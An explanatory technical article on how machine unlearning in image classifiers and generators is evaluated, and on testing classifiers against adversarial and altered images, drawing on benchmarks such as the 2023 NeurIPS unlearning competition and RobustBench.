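An unlearned model should still classify some of the forgotten images correctly, because a model retrained without them would too. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 that classified 98% of its forget set correctly. The reference model, retrained without those images, classified 55% of them correctly, the same as its accuracy on the test set. An unlearned model that scored 0% on them would be further from the reference than the original model was.

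Retraining is the simplest form of exact unlearning. A second form divides the training set into parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. Removing one image then requires retraining only one network. But with ten parts, a forget set of 200 random images almost certainly includes some from every part, so all ten networks must be retrained. Each network also learns from fewer images, which lowers accuracy on small datasets. Most research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of the existing network but does not guarantee that the images' influence is fully removed.

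The largest models are too expensive to retrain as a reference. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. A ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 costs about 23 cents, so ten retrained references cost $2.30 and 512 cost about $120. Some of the tests below need hundreds of them. But nobody needs to unlearn from a network that they can retrain in seven minutes, so a result on CIFAR-10 is only useful if it carries over to models that are too expensive to retrain.

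Pairing CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is still standard. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair for its main comparison of unlearning methods, as Hayes and colleagues did two years earlier. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) uses celebrity photographs, but shrinks them to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels for its ResNet-18.

### Running the comparison

The researcher first chooses what the model should forget, which also determines how the retrained reference will behave.

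| Forget set | Example | Retrained reference on the forgotten images | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images | Classifies most of them correctly | Unrelated users ask for deletion |
| A whole class | Every frog | Never answers "frog" | A service drops a category |
| One person's photographs | Every picture of one celebrity | Judges the person's smile about as well as a stranger's | One person asks for deletion |

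The researcher then trains the original model on all the training images and the reference model on the retain set, using the same settings for both. The unlearning method is then applied to the original model. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Cadet and colleagues used 7,500 training images for validation, 4,250 for the forget set and 38,250 for the retain set. Near-copies of an image belong in the same set as the image.

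The simplest unlearning method is fine-tuning, which continues training on only the retain set in the expectation that the network will gradually forget the rest. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the error on the forget set. NegGrad+ combines the two methods. SCRUB trains the network to give answers that differ from the original model's on the forget set but stay close to them on the retain set.

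Finally, the researcher compares forgetting, accuracy and running time. Hsu and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10's airplanes, 2,500 images, and averaged three trials. Their attack tries to recognise training images from the model's outputs. The table shows how often it failed on the forgotten images. The last column shows how many epochs of further training it took to bring the error on those images back to within 5% of the original model's.

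| Model | Forgotten images classified correctly | Test accuracy | Attack failure rate | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 94.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Retrained reference | 90.5% | 93.3% | 22.5% | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 94.3% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 38.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 86.0% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 87.6% | 92.7% | 7.1% | Over 30 |
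| RURK | 85.4% | 92.6% | 18.2% | Over 30 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the model. Gradient ascent damaged the model, which then missed most of the forgotten airplanes. A model that had never seen them would recognise nine in ten. The NegGrad+ model scores well in the first three columns, but it relearned the airplanes in one epoch, while the reference model needed about 17. This suggests that the NegGrad+ model had probably kept much of the information it was supposed to lose.

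Hsu and colleagues summarise each method by its average gap from the reference in four measures: accuracy on the retained, forgotten and test images, and the attack's failure rate. NegGrad+ has gaps of 0.72, 4.53, 1.28 and 4.32 points, which average 2.71. Their own method, RURK, averages 2.65. With three trials, a difference of 0.06 is too small to be meaningful. The average also leaves out relearning time, where the two methods differ most.

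Approximate methods save time. Cadet and colleagues compared 18 of them, and the six they considered best ran between 4.7 and 17.5 times as fast as retraining on CIFAR-10. But those times exclude the search for good settings, in which they tried 300 combinations for each method and chose the winner partly by how closely it matched a retrained model. If every trial took as long as the final run, finding settings for a method seven times as fast as retraining would take as long as about 43 retrainings. A company that can't afford to retrain would also have no retrained model to compare against, so it couldn't choose settings this way.

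### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

The largest public test of unlearning was a competition attached to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and hosted on Kaggle from September to November 2023. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. The task imitated a service that estimates people's ages from photographs and then receives requests from some users to delete their data.

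The competition's organisers trained a ResNet-18 on CASIA-SURF, a face dataset, to sort people into ten age groups. The model reached 99.0% accuracy on its training images and 96.4% on the test images. The forget set contained about 2% of the training images, and nobody had photographs in both the forget set and the retain set. Nearly all the images in the forget set came from the most common age group, so the competition barely tested whether a model can forget people in rare ones.

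Entrants submitted code without seeing the images, the models or the details of the attacks used to judge their work. The organisers ran each program 512 times, starting from the same original model, and compared the results with 512 retrained models. All 512 runs had to finish within eight hours, which left less than a minute for each. The final ranking used a new division of the data into forget and retain sets, so that a method could not win merely by suiting the first division.

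### Estimating ε from an attacker's errors

The competition used a definition adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much the result of a computation reveals about a single record. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so the definition compares the probabilities of ending up with particular models. An unlearning method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning for a given dataset, forget set and training method if, for every set R of possible models,

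Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every model with the same probability, and unlearning is exact. A larger ε allows the probabilities to differ by a larger factor, and δ allows a small exception to that limit. The competition fixed δ at a small value and estimated ε.

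Nobody can check every set of possible models, so the organisers used attackers that look at a model and guess whether it was unlearned or retrained. A false positive is an unlearned model that the attacker takes for a retrained one, and a false negative is a retrained model that it takes for an unlearned one. If ε is small, no attacker can keep both error rates low. The observed rates, FPR and FNR, therefore give an estimate:

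ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)

Suppose an attacker has a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.20, and δ is zero. The first expression is ln(0.95 / 0.20) = ln 4.75, or about 1.56. The second is larger, at ln(0.80 / 0.05) = ln 16, so ε is about 2.77. The attacker answers "retrained" for 80% of the retrained models and 5% of the unlearned ones, a ratio of 16. If the attacker guessed at random, with both error rates at 0.50, ε would be zero.

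A weak attacker makes poor unlearning look good, so for each forgotten image the organisers tried many attackers and kept the largest ε. Each attacker used only the probability a model gave the image's correct label. Some attackers chose one threshold and guessed "unlearned" on one side of it. Others chose two, because the unlearned models' probabilities sometimes bunched together in the middle of the retrained models' range, where a single threshold can't separate them. An attacker that made no errors gave an infinite ε. The organisers discarded any attacker with only one error rate of zero, since that could easily happen by chance with a limited number of models.

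Each image then earned points, which halved with every increase of 0.5 in ε. An image with an ε of 2.77 earned 1/32 as many points as one with an ε below 0.5. The forgetting quality is the average number of points per image in the forget set. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied this average by the unlearned model's accuracy as a fraction of the reference's, once for the retained images and once for the test images. A method that kept 98% of the reference's accuracy on retained images and 95% on test images kept 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of its points.

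This ε is estimated from a limited family of attackers, so it is not a guarantee. An attacker that studied the weights, or compared the answers to several images at once, might separate the models better and so raise ε. Choosing the best thresholds on the same models used to measure the errors, however, exaggerates ε. Triantafillou and colleagues checked this with fresh models and found that forgetting quality rose somewhat, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

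### What the competition found

Most of the leading entries damaged the network and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The winners pushed the network's predictions for the images to be forgotten towards equal probabilities for all ten age groups. They then alternated ordinary training on the retain set with training that made the network's outputs for forgotten and retained images less alike. The team in fourth place reset the 99% of weights closest to zero before retraining. In the later analysis, this method had the best forgetting quality but lost many points for accuracy.

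Several entries beat the established methods, which Triantafillou and colleagues had tuned with a small search over settings, using the competition's own score. The entrants still had an advantage, because they had spent nearly three months improving their methods for this task, while the inventors of the established methods may have designed them for other purposes.

For the transfer test, the organisers used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters labelled by writer. They cut it to 30,400 images, the size of the face dataset, and removed 467 images, the work of some of the writers. They tried each method with its settings from the face task and again after light tuning. The method that resets 99% of the weights was by far the best without tuning. After light tuning, Random Label, an older method that trains on the forgotten images with random labels and then repairs the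 network, beat some of the leading entries. The organisers found no good settings for the competition's winner, though a longer search might have.

Cadet and colleagues also found the winner less reliable on other datasets and networks. They ranked the runner-up first overall. That method resets the weights that matter least to a combined error on the forgotten and retained images, then trains mostly those. The fifth-placed method, which swaps the rows and columns of the network's image filters before retraining, also ranked highly and was the fastest of the leading methods. Triantafillou and colleagues had left it out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it.

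A method can rank highly overall and still fail on one dataset. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the competition's runner-up reached only 38% test accuracy, compared with 55% for the reference, while the winner matched the reference almost exactly. For choosing a method, the results on the dataset and network closest to one's own are more useful than the overall ranking.

The evaluation takes a lot of computation even for small networks. The most careful version that Triantafillou and colleagues ran repeats the measurement 20 times, each time with 1,024 new unlearned models and 1,024 new retrained ones, so it requires 20,480 retrained models in total. Versions that reuse models need less computation and gave nearly the same ranking, although the one that needs the least, which the competition used, underestimated the winner. If checking an unlearned model takes more computation than retraining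 it, a company might as well retrain. The evaluation is worth running only if one thorough test of a method also holds for later forget sets, and the FEMNIST results are a reason to doubt that.

### Why matching accuracy is not enough

The most common measure of forgetting is the accuracy gap, the difference between the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set and the reference model's. In the competition's face task, the fine-tuned model classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 85.6% for the retrained reference. The eight-point gap correctly indicates that fine-tuning caused too little forgetting, and its forgetting quality was also poor.

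A small accuracy gap between an unlearned model and the reference doesn't show that the method forgot well. Triantafillou and colleagues found methods with similar accuracy gaps and very different forgetting quality. Suppose the reference classifies 856 of 1,000 forgotten images correctly. An unlearned model could also get 856 right but misclassify a different set of 144. Or it could get the same 856 right with a typical confidence of 99%, compared with the reference's 70%. The gap is zero in both cases, but an attacker who looked at individual images could still tell the models apart.

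The accuracy gap is also easy to close artificially. Gradient ascent lowers accuracy on the forget set step by step, so a researcher can stop when accuracy matches the reference model's, even if the network still contains information about the forget set. The gap is useful for ruling methods out, and measuring it takes very little computation once a retrained reference exists.

### Membership inference, one image at a time

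A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. For unlearning, the attack is adapted to distinguish forgotten images from images that the model was never trained on. The usual version applies one rule to all images, such as counting an image as training data if the model gives its correct label a probability above 90%.

Using one probability threshold for all images works badly because images differ in difficulty. A model may assign a probability of 95% to the label "dog" for a clear photograph of a dog, whether or not it trained on that photograph. If the dog is half hidden behind a sofa, a probability of 70% might be strong evidence that the model trained on the picture.

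Hayes and colleagues build a separate test for each image. They train many models on different samples of the data, so that some learn and then unlearn the image and others are trained without it. They record the probability p that each model gives to the correct label and convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)), which brings the distribution of values closer to a bell curve. They fit one curve to the values from the unlearned models and another to the values from the models trained without the image. For a new model, they calculate which curve fits its value better.

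For example, suppose the converted values average 3 for the unlearned models and 1 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 1. A new model gives the correct label a probability of 92.4%, which converts to 2.5. At 2.5, the height of the first curve is proportional to e^(−0.125), or 0.88, and the height of the second to e^(−1.125), or 0.32. The probability that the model had learned and unlearned the image is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.32), or 73%. If unlearning were perfect, the curves would coincide and this probability would always be 50%.

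For CIFAR-10, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the training images. They had each network unlearn 40 different sets of 200 dog images, producing 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, both the ordinary attack and the image-by-image attack were more than 78% accurate. The two best unlearning methods, including SCRUB, reduced the ordinary attack's accuracy to below 55%, close to guessing. The image-by-image attack remained clearly more successful, so the published claims of privacy had relied on weak attacks.

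They also found that unlearning can harm people who never asked for their data to be removed. With those two methods, more than half of the retained images became easier to identify as training data. Images are also forgotten at different speeds, so a method that stops at one point for the whole forget set forgets some images only partly and goes too far with others.

The networks in this experiment reached only 73% test accuracy because they trained on half the data, without mirrored or shifted copies. Such networks memorise more than usual, which makes the attack easier. Cadet and colleagues trained with altered copies and applied the same kind of attack to the best methods in their comparison. The competition's second- and fifth-placed methods resisted it well on CIFAR-10. Hayes and colleagues attacked neither of these methods, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The image-by-image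 attack defeats many methods, so there is little reason to believe that a new method protects privacy if it hasn't been tested against this attack.

Even when an attack succeeds, its results should be compared with those on the retrained reference model. On CIFAR-100, Cadet and colleagues found that an ordinary attack picked out 10% of the forget set in all ten runs of the retrained model, which was not trained on those images. The attack probably picked them out because of how they looked.

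*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates two questions that such attacks tend to mix: whether an outsider can discover that an image was once in the data, and whether the model has lost what it learned from the image. A model that gives absurd answers for forgotten faces may have lost nearly everything it learned about them and still reveal whose faces someone wanted removed.

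### Forgetting a class without changing the network much

When the forget set is a whole class, the retrained reference never predicts that class, and a very small change can make another model do the same. The last layer of a classifier, often called its head, turns the network's internal representation of an image into one score per class. Subtracting a large number from the "frog" score lowers accuracy on frogs to 0%, the same as the reference's. The rest of the network still represents frogs as well as before, and undoing the subtraction immediately restores the accuracy.

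Some published unlearning methods leave most of the network unchanged. Cadet and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changing only the final layer often fails to remove the information. In the airplane experiment by Hsu and colleagues, a network with only its last part retrained still classified 98.9% of the images it was meant to forget correctly, compared with 90.5% for the reference model.

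A better test is to freeze the network, train a new last layer on a few images of every class, including the forgotten one, and measure how accurately the network recognises that class. The retrained reference model should be tested the same way, because the features it learned from toads and lizards may be good enough to recognise frogs, even though frogs were not in its training data. Only a higher accuracy than the reference model's is therefore evidence of incomplete forgetting.

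Membership inference can fail to detect that a model still remembers data it was meant to forget. Andreou and colleagues used six methods to remove five people from a classifier that names celebrities, applying each method to two kinds of network. In all 12 cases, the score of their membership attack was within 0.05 of the reference model's. Judged by that score alone, one of the ResNet-18 models would have passed, yet it had forgotten almost nothing and recognised the removed people in new photographs more often than the reference model did, by 89 percentage points.

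### Hard images and poisoned data

A random forget set is mostly easy images, which the network could classify correctly without training on them. Removing them changes little, so almost any unlearning method looks adequate. The hard cases are images that the network had to memorise, such as an oddly lit cat that it would otherwise classify as a dog.

Some images are hard to forget under nearly every method. Triantafillou and colleagues found examples with an ε close to the highest measurable value under all 12 methods they compared. Cadet and colleagues found CIFAR-100 images that an ordinary attack identified in all ten runs for 13 of the 18 methods. But the best methods in the competition often disagreed about which images were hardest, so a forget set that is difficult for one method may be easier for another. Researchers have begun to search for the worst forget sets. A paper that reports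 only random forget sets should at least give results for the worst-forgotten images as well as the average.

Researchers can also test forgetting with poisoned data, which are training examples that somebody has altered to make a model misbehave. Because the harm is visible in the model's behaviour, they can check whether it goes away after they try to make the model forget those examples. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which found that poisoning can prevent complete forgetting.

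A harmless version of this test uses wrong labels. A researcher swaps the labels of some cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, trains a model and counts how often it confuses the two. The mislabelled images then become the forget set. If the model confuses cats and dogs in 18% of cases before unlearning and 15% afterwards, while a retrained reference model confuses them in 8%, unlearning has removed less than a third of the damage. The test measures what matters to someone cleaning up bad data, and the result doesn't depend on the strength of an attacker. However, the test assumes that the researcher knows which images are bad, which is often untrue.

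### Traces around a forgotten image

An unlearned model can agree with the reference on a forgotten image and disagree on slightly altered copies of it. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. They make many copies of the image with small changes to the pixels and calculate

r = (share of copies the unlearned model classifies correctly) / (share the reference classifies correctly)

If the unlearned model correctly classifies 90 of 100 altered copies of an image and the reference model correctly classifies 60, r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still retains information about the image. When the alterations were small, more than 7% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images showed residual knowledge. Two models retrained with different seeds would also disagree about some altered copies, so the 7% is most informative when compared with the same figure for a second retrained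 model.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement of this kind is inevitable, but their guarantee is weak, so the measurements are better evidence of a practical problem. The guarantee assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and the probability it gives can't exceed 2δ / (1 − e^−ε), which is about 3% when ε is 1 and δ is 0.01.

### Removing one person's photographs

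Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, criticise the practice of testing unlearning by removing whole classes from CIFAR-10, SVHN or MNIST. In practice, people ask a company to forget their own data rather than a whole class such as the digit 7, and the model must then keep doing the same job for everyone else. A model that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling would be useless if it lost either class.

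MUFAC and MUCAC are two face benchmarks for testing whether a model has forgotten its data. MUFAC has about 13,000 photographs of people in South Korea, and the model's task is to estimate their age group. MUCAC uses 30,000 pictures from CelebA, with its identity numbers, and the task is to judge whether each face is male, whether it is young and whether it is smiling. Both divide the data by person, so the forget set consists of all the pictures of certain people, except any that have the wrong identity number in CelebA.

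The forgetting score is the accuracy of an attack that tries to tell forgotten faces from unseen ones, minus the 50% expected from guessing. A combined score weights task accuracy and forgetting equally, and its best possible value is 1. The results for MUCAC show a flaw in this combined score.

| Model | Task accuracy | Attack's advantage over guessing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 5.7 points | 0.886 |
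| Retrained reference | 81.4% | 4.4 points | 0.863 |
| SCRUB | 90.7% | 4.8 points | 0.906 |
| Fine-tuning with gradient ascent | 76.1% | 1.5 points | 0.865 |

The original model, which has forgotten nothing, gets a better combined score than the reference, which was trained without photographs of the people to be forgotten. The reference is less accurate, probably because it had fewer photographs to learn from, and higher accuracy raises the score whether or not a model has forgotten anything. The attack is also too weak to be much use, since its advantage over guessing is only 1.3 points lower on the reference than on the original. On MUFAC, where the original model is easier to attack, the reference scores higher.

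The forgotten and unseen faces belong to different people, so an attack may detect differences between the two groups that are unrelated to memory. That would explain why it beats guessing even against the reference. On MUCAC, the last method in the table reduced the attack's success below its level against the reference, which is a sign of excessive forgetting, but the score counts this as an improvement. Comparing each result with the reference's, as the competition did, avoids this mistake.

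### How many runs a comparison needs

Unlearning results can vary far more between random seeds than an ordinary classifier's accuracy does, because chance affects the original model, the choice of forget set, the unlearning step and the reference.

Andreou and colleagues ran their comparison on the celebrity photographs with ten seeds. When they removed a random 0.1% of the training images, one method on ResNet-18 averaged 49 points below the reference on the forget set, with a standard deviation of 34 points. On a larger network, another method averaged 55 points below, with a standard deviation of 38. Results varied so much between seeds that a single run could have made either method look nearly perfect or very poor.

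Part of this variation is due to the tiny forget set. It holds 0.1% of 17,534 photographs, which is at most 18, so each photograph changes the accuracy by more than five points. The forget set also changed with the seed. With thousands of forgotten images, as in most CIFAR-10 experiments, the variation should be much smaller, but a paper has to show this. With a standard deviation of 34 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 20 points, and the average of ten has about 11. On CIFAR-10, ten seeds per method are practical and a sensible minimum.

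### Removing classes and concepts from generators

The class-removal test also works for image generators that can produce pictures of a requested class. A researcher trains a small diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and generates pictures of each class before and after applying an unlearning method to make the model forget airplanes. A separate classifier measures what share of the pictures requested as airplanes are recognisable as airplanes. For the other nine classes, the researcher calculates the FID between the generated pictures and real ones. The method passes the basic test if the share of recognisable airplanes falls from, say, 97% to 1% and the FID hardly changes.

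Retraining a reference model is practical here too, but it doesn't settle what a generator should produce for a label it never learned. If the label is "airplane", researchers have to decide whether noise, a blank picture or a picture of another class counts as success. The classifier also has to assign one of ten classes to every picture, even pure noise, and will count some meaningless pictures as airplanes and others as birds, so someone should look at a sample of the pictures.

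Large text-to-image generators need a different procedure. The thing to remove is usually a concept, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character or a kind of offensive picture. Finding every example of it among billions of training pictures is impractical, and so is retraining without them. Researchers therefore run two tests instead of comparing the generator with a retrained one. They use prompts about the concept to see whether it still appears, and prompts about other things to see what the generator has kept.

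COCO's captions usually supply the second set of prompts. The researcher generates pictures from the same captions with the original and the altered generator, then compares the two sets by CLIP Score and by FID, which is measured against real COCO photographs. If the removed concept appears in COCO, as dogs do, the researcher has to leave out the captions that mention it. COCO's object labels help to find the photographs that show it.

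Similar scores before and after the removal show that the generator can still draw everyday scenes, but they are little evidence about concepts close to the one removed. Erasing one painter's style may damage the styles of similar painters, which COCO's captions barely test because they describe snapshots of kitchens and streets. Averages also hide rare failures. If 300 of 30,000 pictures no longer match their captions at all, and their CLIP Scores drop from 0.31 to 0.15, the average falls only from 0.310 to 0.308. Adding prompts about the concepts most similar to the removed one would help. Cadet and colleagues mention newer benchmarks made for generators, including one that tests the removal of styles and objects and another on copyrighted characters and people's portraits.

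After unlearning, an image generator that no longer responds to a concept's name may still produce the concept when a prompt describes it indirectly, and later training can bring it back, even on unrelated images. In such cases the unlearning method stopped the usual prompts from working but left much of the knowledge in the weights. A test should therefore include prompts that the method's developers didn't use, and anyone who trains the generator further needs to repeat the test.

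## Testing against altered and unfamiliar images

A classifier in use receives pictures unlike any in its test set. Somebody may have altered a picture to cause a mistake, a dirty lens may have spoilt it, or it may show something the classifier has no label for. Researchers developed tests for these situations largely on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each test covers only the alterations or unfamiliar pictures its designers chose, so a good score is limited evidence that the classifier will handle others.

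### What an attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, the attacker starts from a test image and may change all 3,072 of its values, but none by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8/255 because programs usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. The limit is about 3% of the full range, and an altered image of a frog usually still looks like a frog.

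The ℓ∞ norm of an alteration is the largest change to any single value. Some tests instead limit the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and their scores aren't comparable with scores under an ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ₂ limit is usually 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which allows an attacker to change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps out of 255 each, or a single value by 127 steps.

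The attacker usually has a full copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel value affects the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. The basic attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every value a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, then recalculates and repeats:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇L))

Here δ is the alteration so far, α is the step size, ∇L is the list of slopes, and "clip" cuts any change larger than 8/255 back to 8/255. With steps of 2/255, a value of 120 that the attack keeps raising goes to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, where it stays.

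Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still classifies correctly after the attack. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, an ordinary network with no defence has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy.

### Training on attacked images

The defence that has lasted is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Its goal is a minimum over a maximum:

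min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with no value of δ above 8/255

The attacker picks the alteration δ that makes the loss on image x with label y as large as possible. Adversarial training then adjusts the weights θ to make this worst loss as small as possible on average. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 3.0 on attacked ones, while network B has 0.3 and 1.2. B is better under the adversarial training objective, even though its loss is higher under the ordinary one.

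Nobody can calculate the true maximum for a large network, so the training program approximates it, typically with ten PGD steps for every batch of images. Each training step then takes about nine times as much computation as a regular one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

A single large step takes much less computation, but it can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a network trained with the plain one-step method at a limit of 16/255 that correctly classified 74.61% of ordinary images but none of the images attacked by a stronger method. Such a network has learned to withstand only the one-step attack, and its accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal the problem.

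### Why early defences failed

Many other defences looked effective only because the attack used to test them did not work properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made the slopes that PGD follows useless without removing the network's mistakes. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the limits that the defences' inventors had set.

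One kind of defence rounds pixel values to a few coarse levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through such a step as usual, but calculated the slopes as if the step had left the image unchanged. These slopes are slightly wrong but close enough to guide the attack.

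Other defences randomly cropped or resized each image, so a slope calculated for one version was misleading for the next. The researchers averaged the slopes over many random versions. Some defences passed the image through a long loop of calculations, in which slopes shrink to nothing or grow extremely large. For these, the researchers rewrote the problem to search the loop's possible outputs directly.

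Four of the seven defences had been claimed to be robust on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255. Without added adversarial training, their robust accuracies were between 0% and 9%. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 47%.

Anyone testing a new defence can check for the same fault. PGD with many steps should fool the network more often than PGD with one, and an attacker with a copy of the network should succeed more often than one without. Raising the limit should lower robust accuracy, and removing it should bring robust accuracy to zero, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. If random changes fool the network where PGD fails, PGD isn't working. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence is robust, since an attack designed for it may still succeed.

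### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Designing a special attack for every defence takes expert time, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks that need no tuning. Three use the network's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The set is much harder to withstand than PGD alone. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, one network's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

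RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack and restricts entry to rule out defences that merely disable slope-based attacks. It also lists a "best known" robust accuracy, which is lower if somebody has found a stronger attack on that model. These were some of its CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 as of April 2026:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
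| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The best robust accuracy on the list is 73.71%, so the strongest defended network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images. The best score rose almost 22 points between the 2018 entry and late 2020, but only eight since. A vision transformer may be slightly ahead. Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), but they measured this themselves, and the leaderboard doesn't include the model.

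*MeanSparse* (2024), in the last row of the table, takes the 2024 leader and adds an operation that flattens small variations in the network's features. It claims a record of 75.28%. An attack that calculated slopes around the added operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done with rounding in 2018, lowered the model's score to 73.10%. That is below the 73.71% of the network it was built on, so the operation probably added no real robustness. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) still gives 75.28% for MeanSparse and calls it the most robust model.

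Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy models lose on ordinary images when they are made robust. He compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on this leaderboard with undefended ones. The defended models average 87.5% accuracy on ordinary images, which is 7.6 points below undefended networks of the same or a similar design and 12 points below the best undefended model, at 99.5%. On CIFAR-100 the gaps are 17.5 and 29.5 points. The comparisons by design are rough because Bunzel had to substitute a related network in about half the cases across all his tests.

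The best defended models lose less accuracy on ordinary images, but the size of the loss depends on the undefended model used for comparison. The 2024 leader is only 1.1 points less accurate than RobustBench's undefended network. However, it makes 632 mistakes in 10,000 ordinary images, compared with 50 for a model with 99.5% accuracy.

An AutoAttack score applies to only one dataset and one limit on the size of the alteration. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network design with ten-step adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The score is also an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. A few defences have a mathematical proof that no alteration within the limit can change certain answers, which gives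 a lower bound as well. One such network on RobustBench, with an ordinary accuracy of 44.73%, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

### Larger networks, and pictures that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would close the gap. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from several diffusion models, and fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images. For training images as good as real ones, the main formula is

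loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point. A larger training run, with 300 million different artificial images, produced the 73.71% on the leaderboard.

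They also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The prediction extends far beyond the experiments, which used a little over 10²² operations altogether, and it assumes today's training methods. It is good evidence that more computing power alone won't solve the problem soon, but weaker evidence for the exact limit.

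To find out what caused the ceiling, three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the team's best network had got wrong. They judged 727 to be invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed what its label named. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The attack had turned a picture of one animal into a passable picture of another, without changing any pixel value by more than 8.

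If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. These percentages are approximate, because three colleagues are a very small sample and they also made mistakes on the unaltered versions. But it is easy to see that some altered images are invalid, so 100% is the wrong target for this test. The attack creates new alterations for every network, so a list of invalid images made for one network can't simply be reused for another.

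### Whether real attackers work this way

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object that the test doesn't correspond to any particular security problem. Real attackers seldom have to start from a picture someone else chose, and even those who do rarely gain anything by making their changes invisible.

The paper's best example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade a program that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate has to keep the match watchable, but can crop it, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers don't mind these changes because they want the pirate to succeed. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 8/255 rules out all of these tricks, which people already use.

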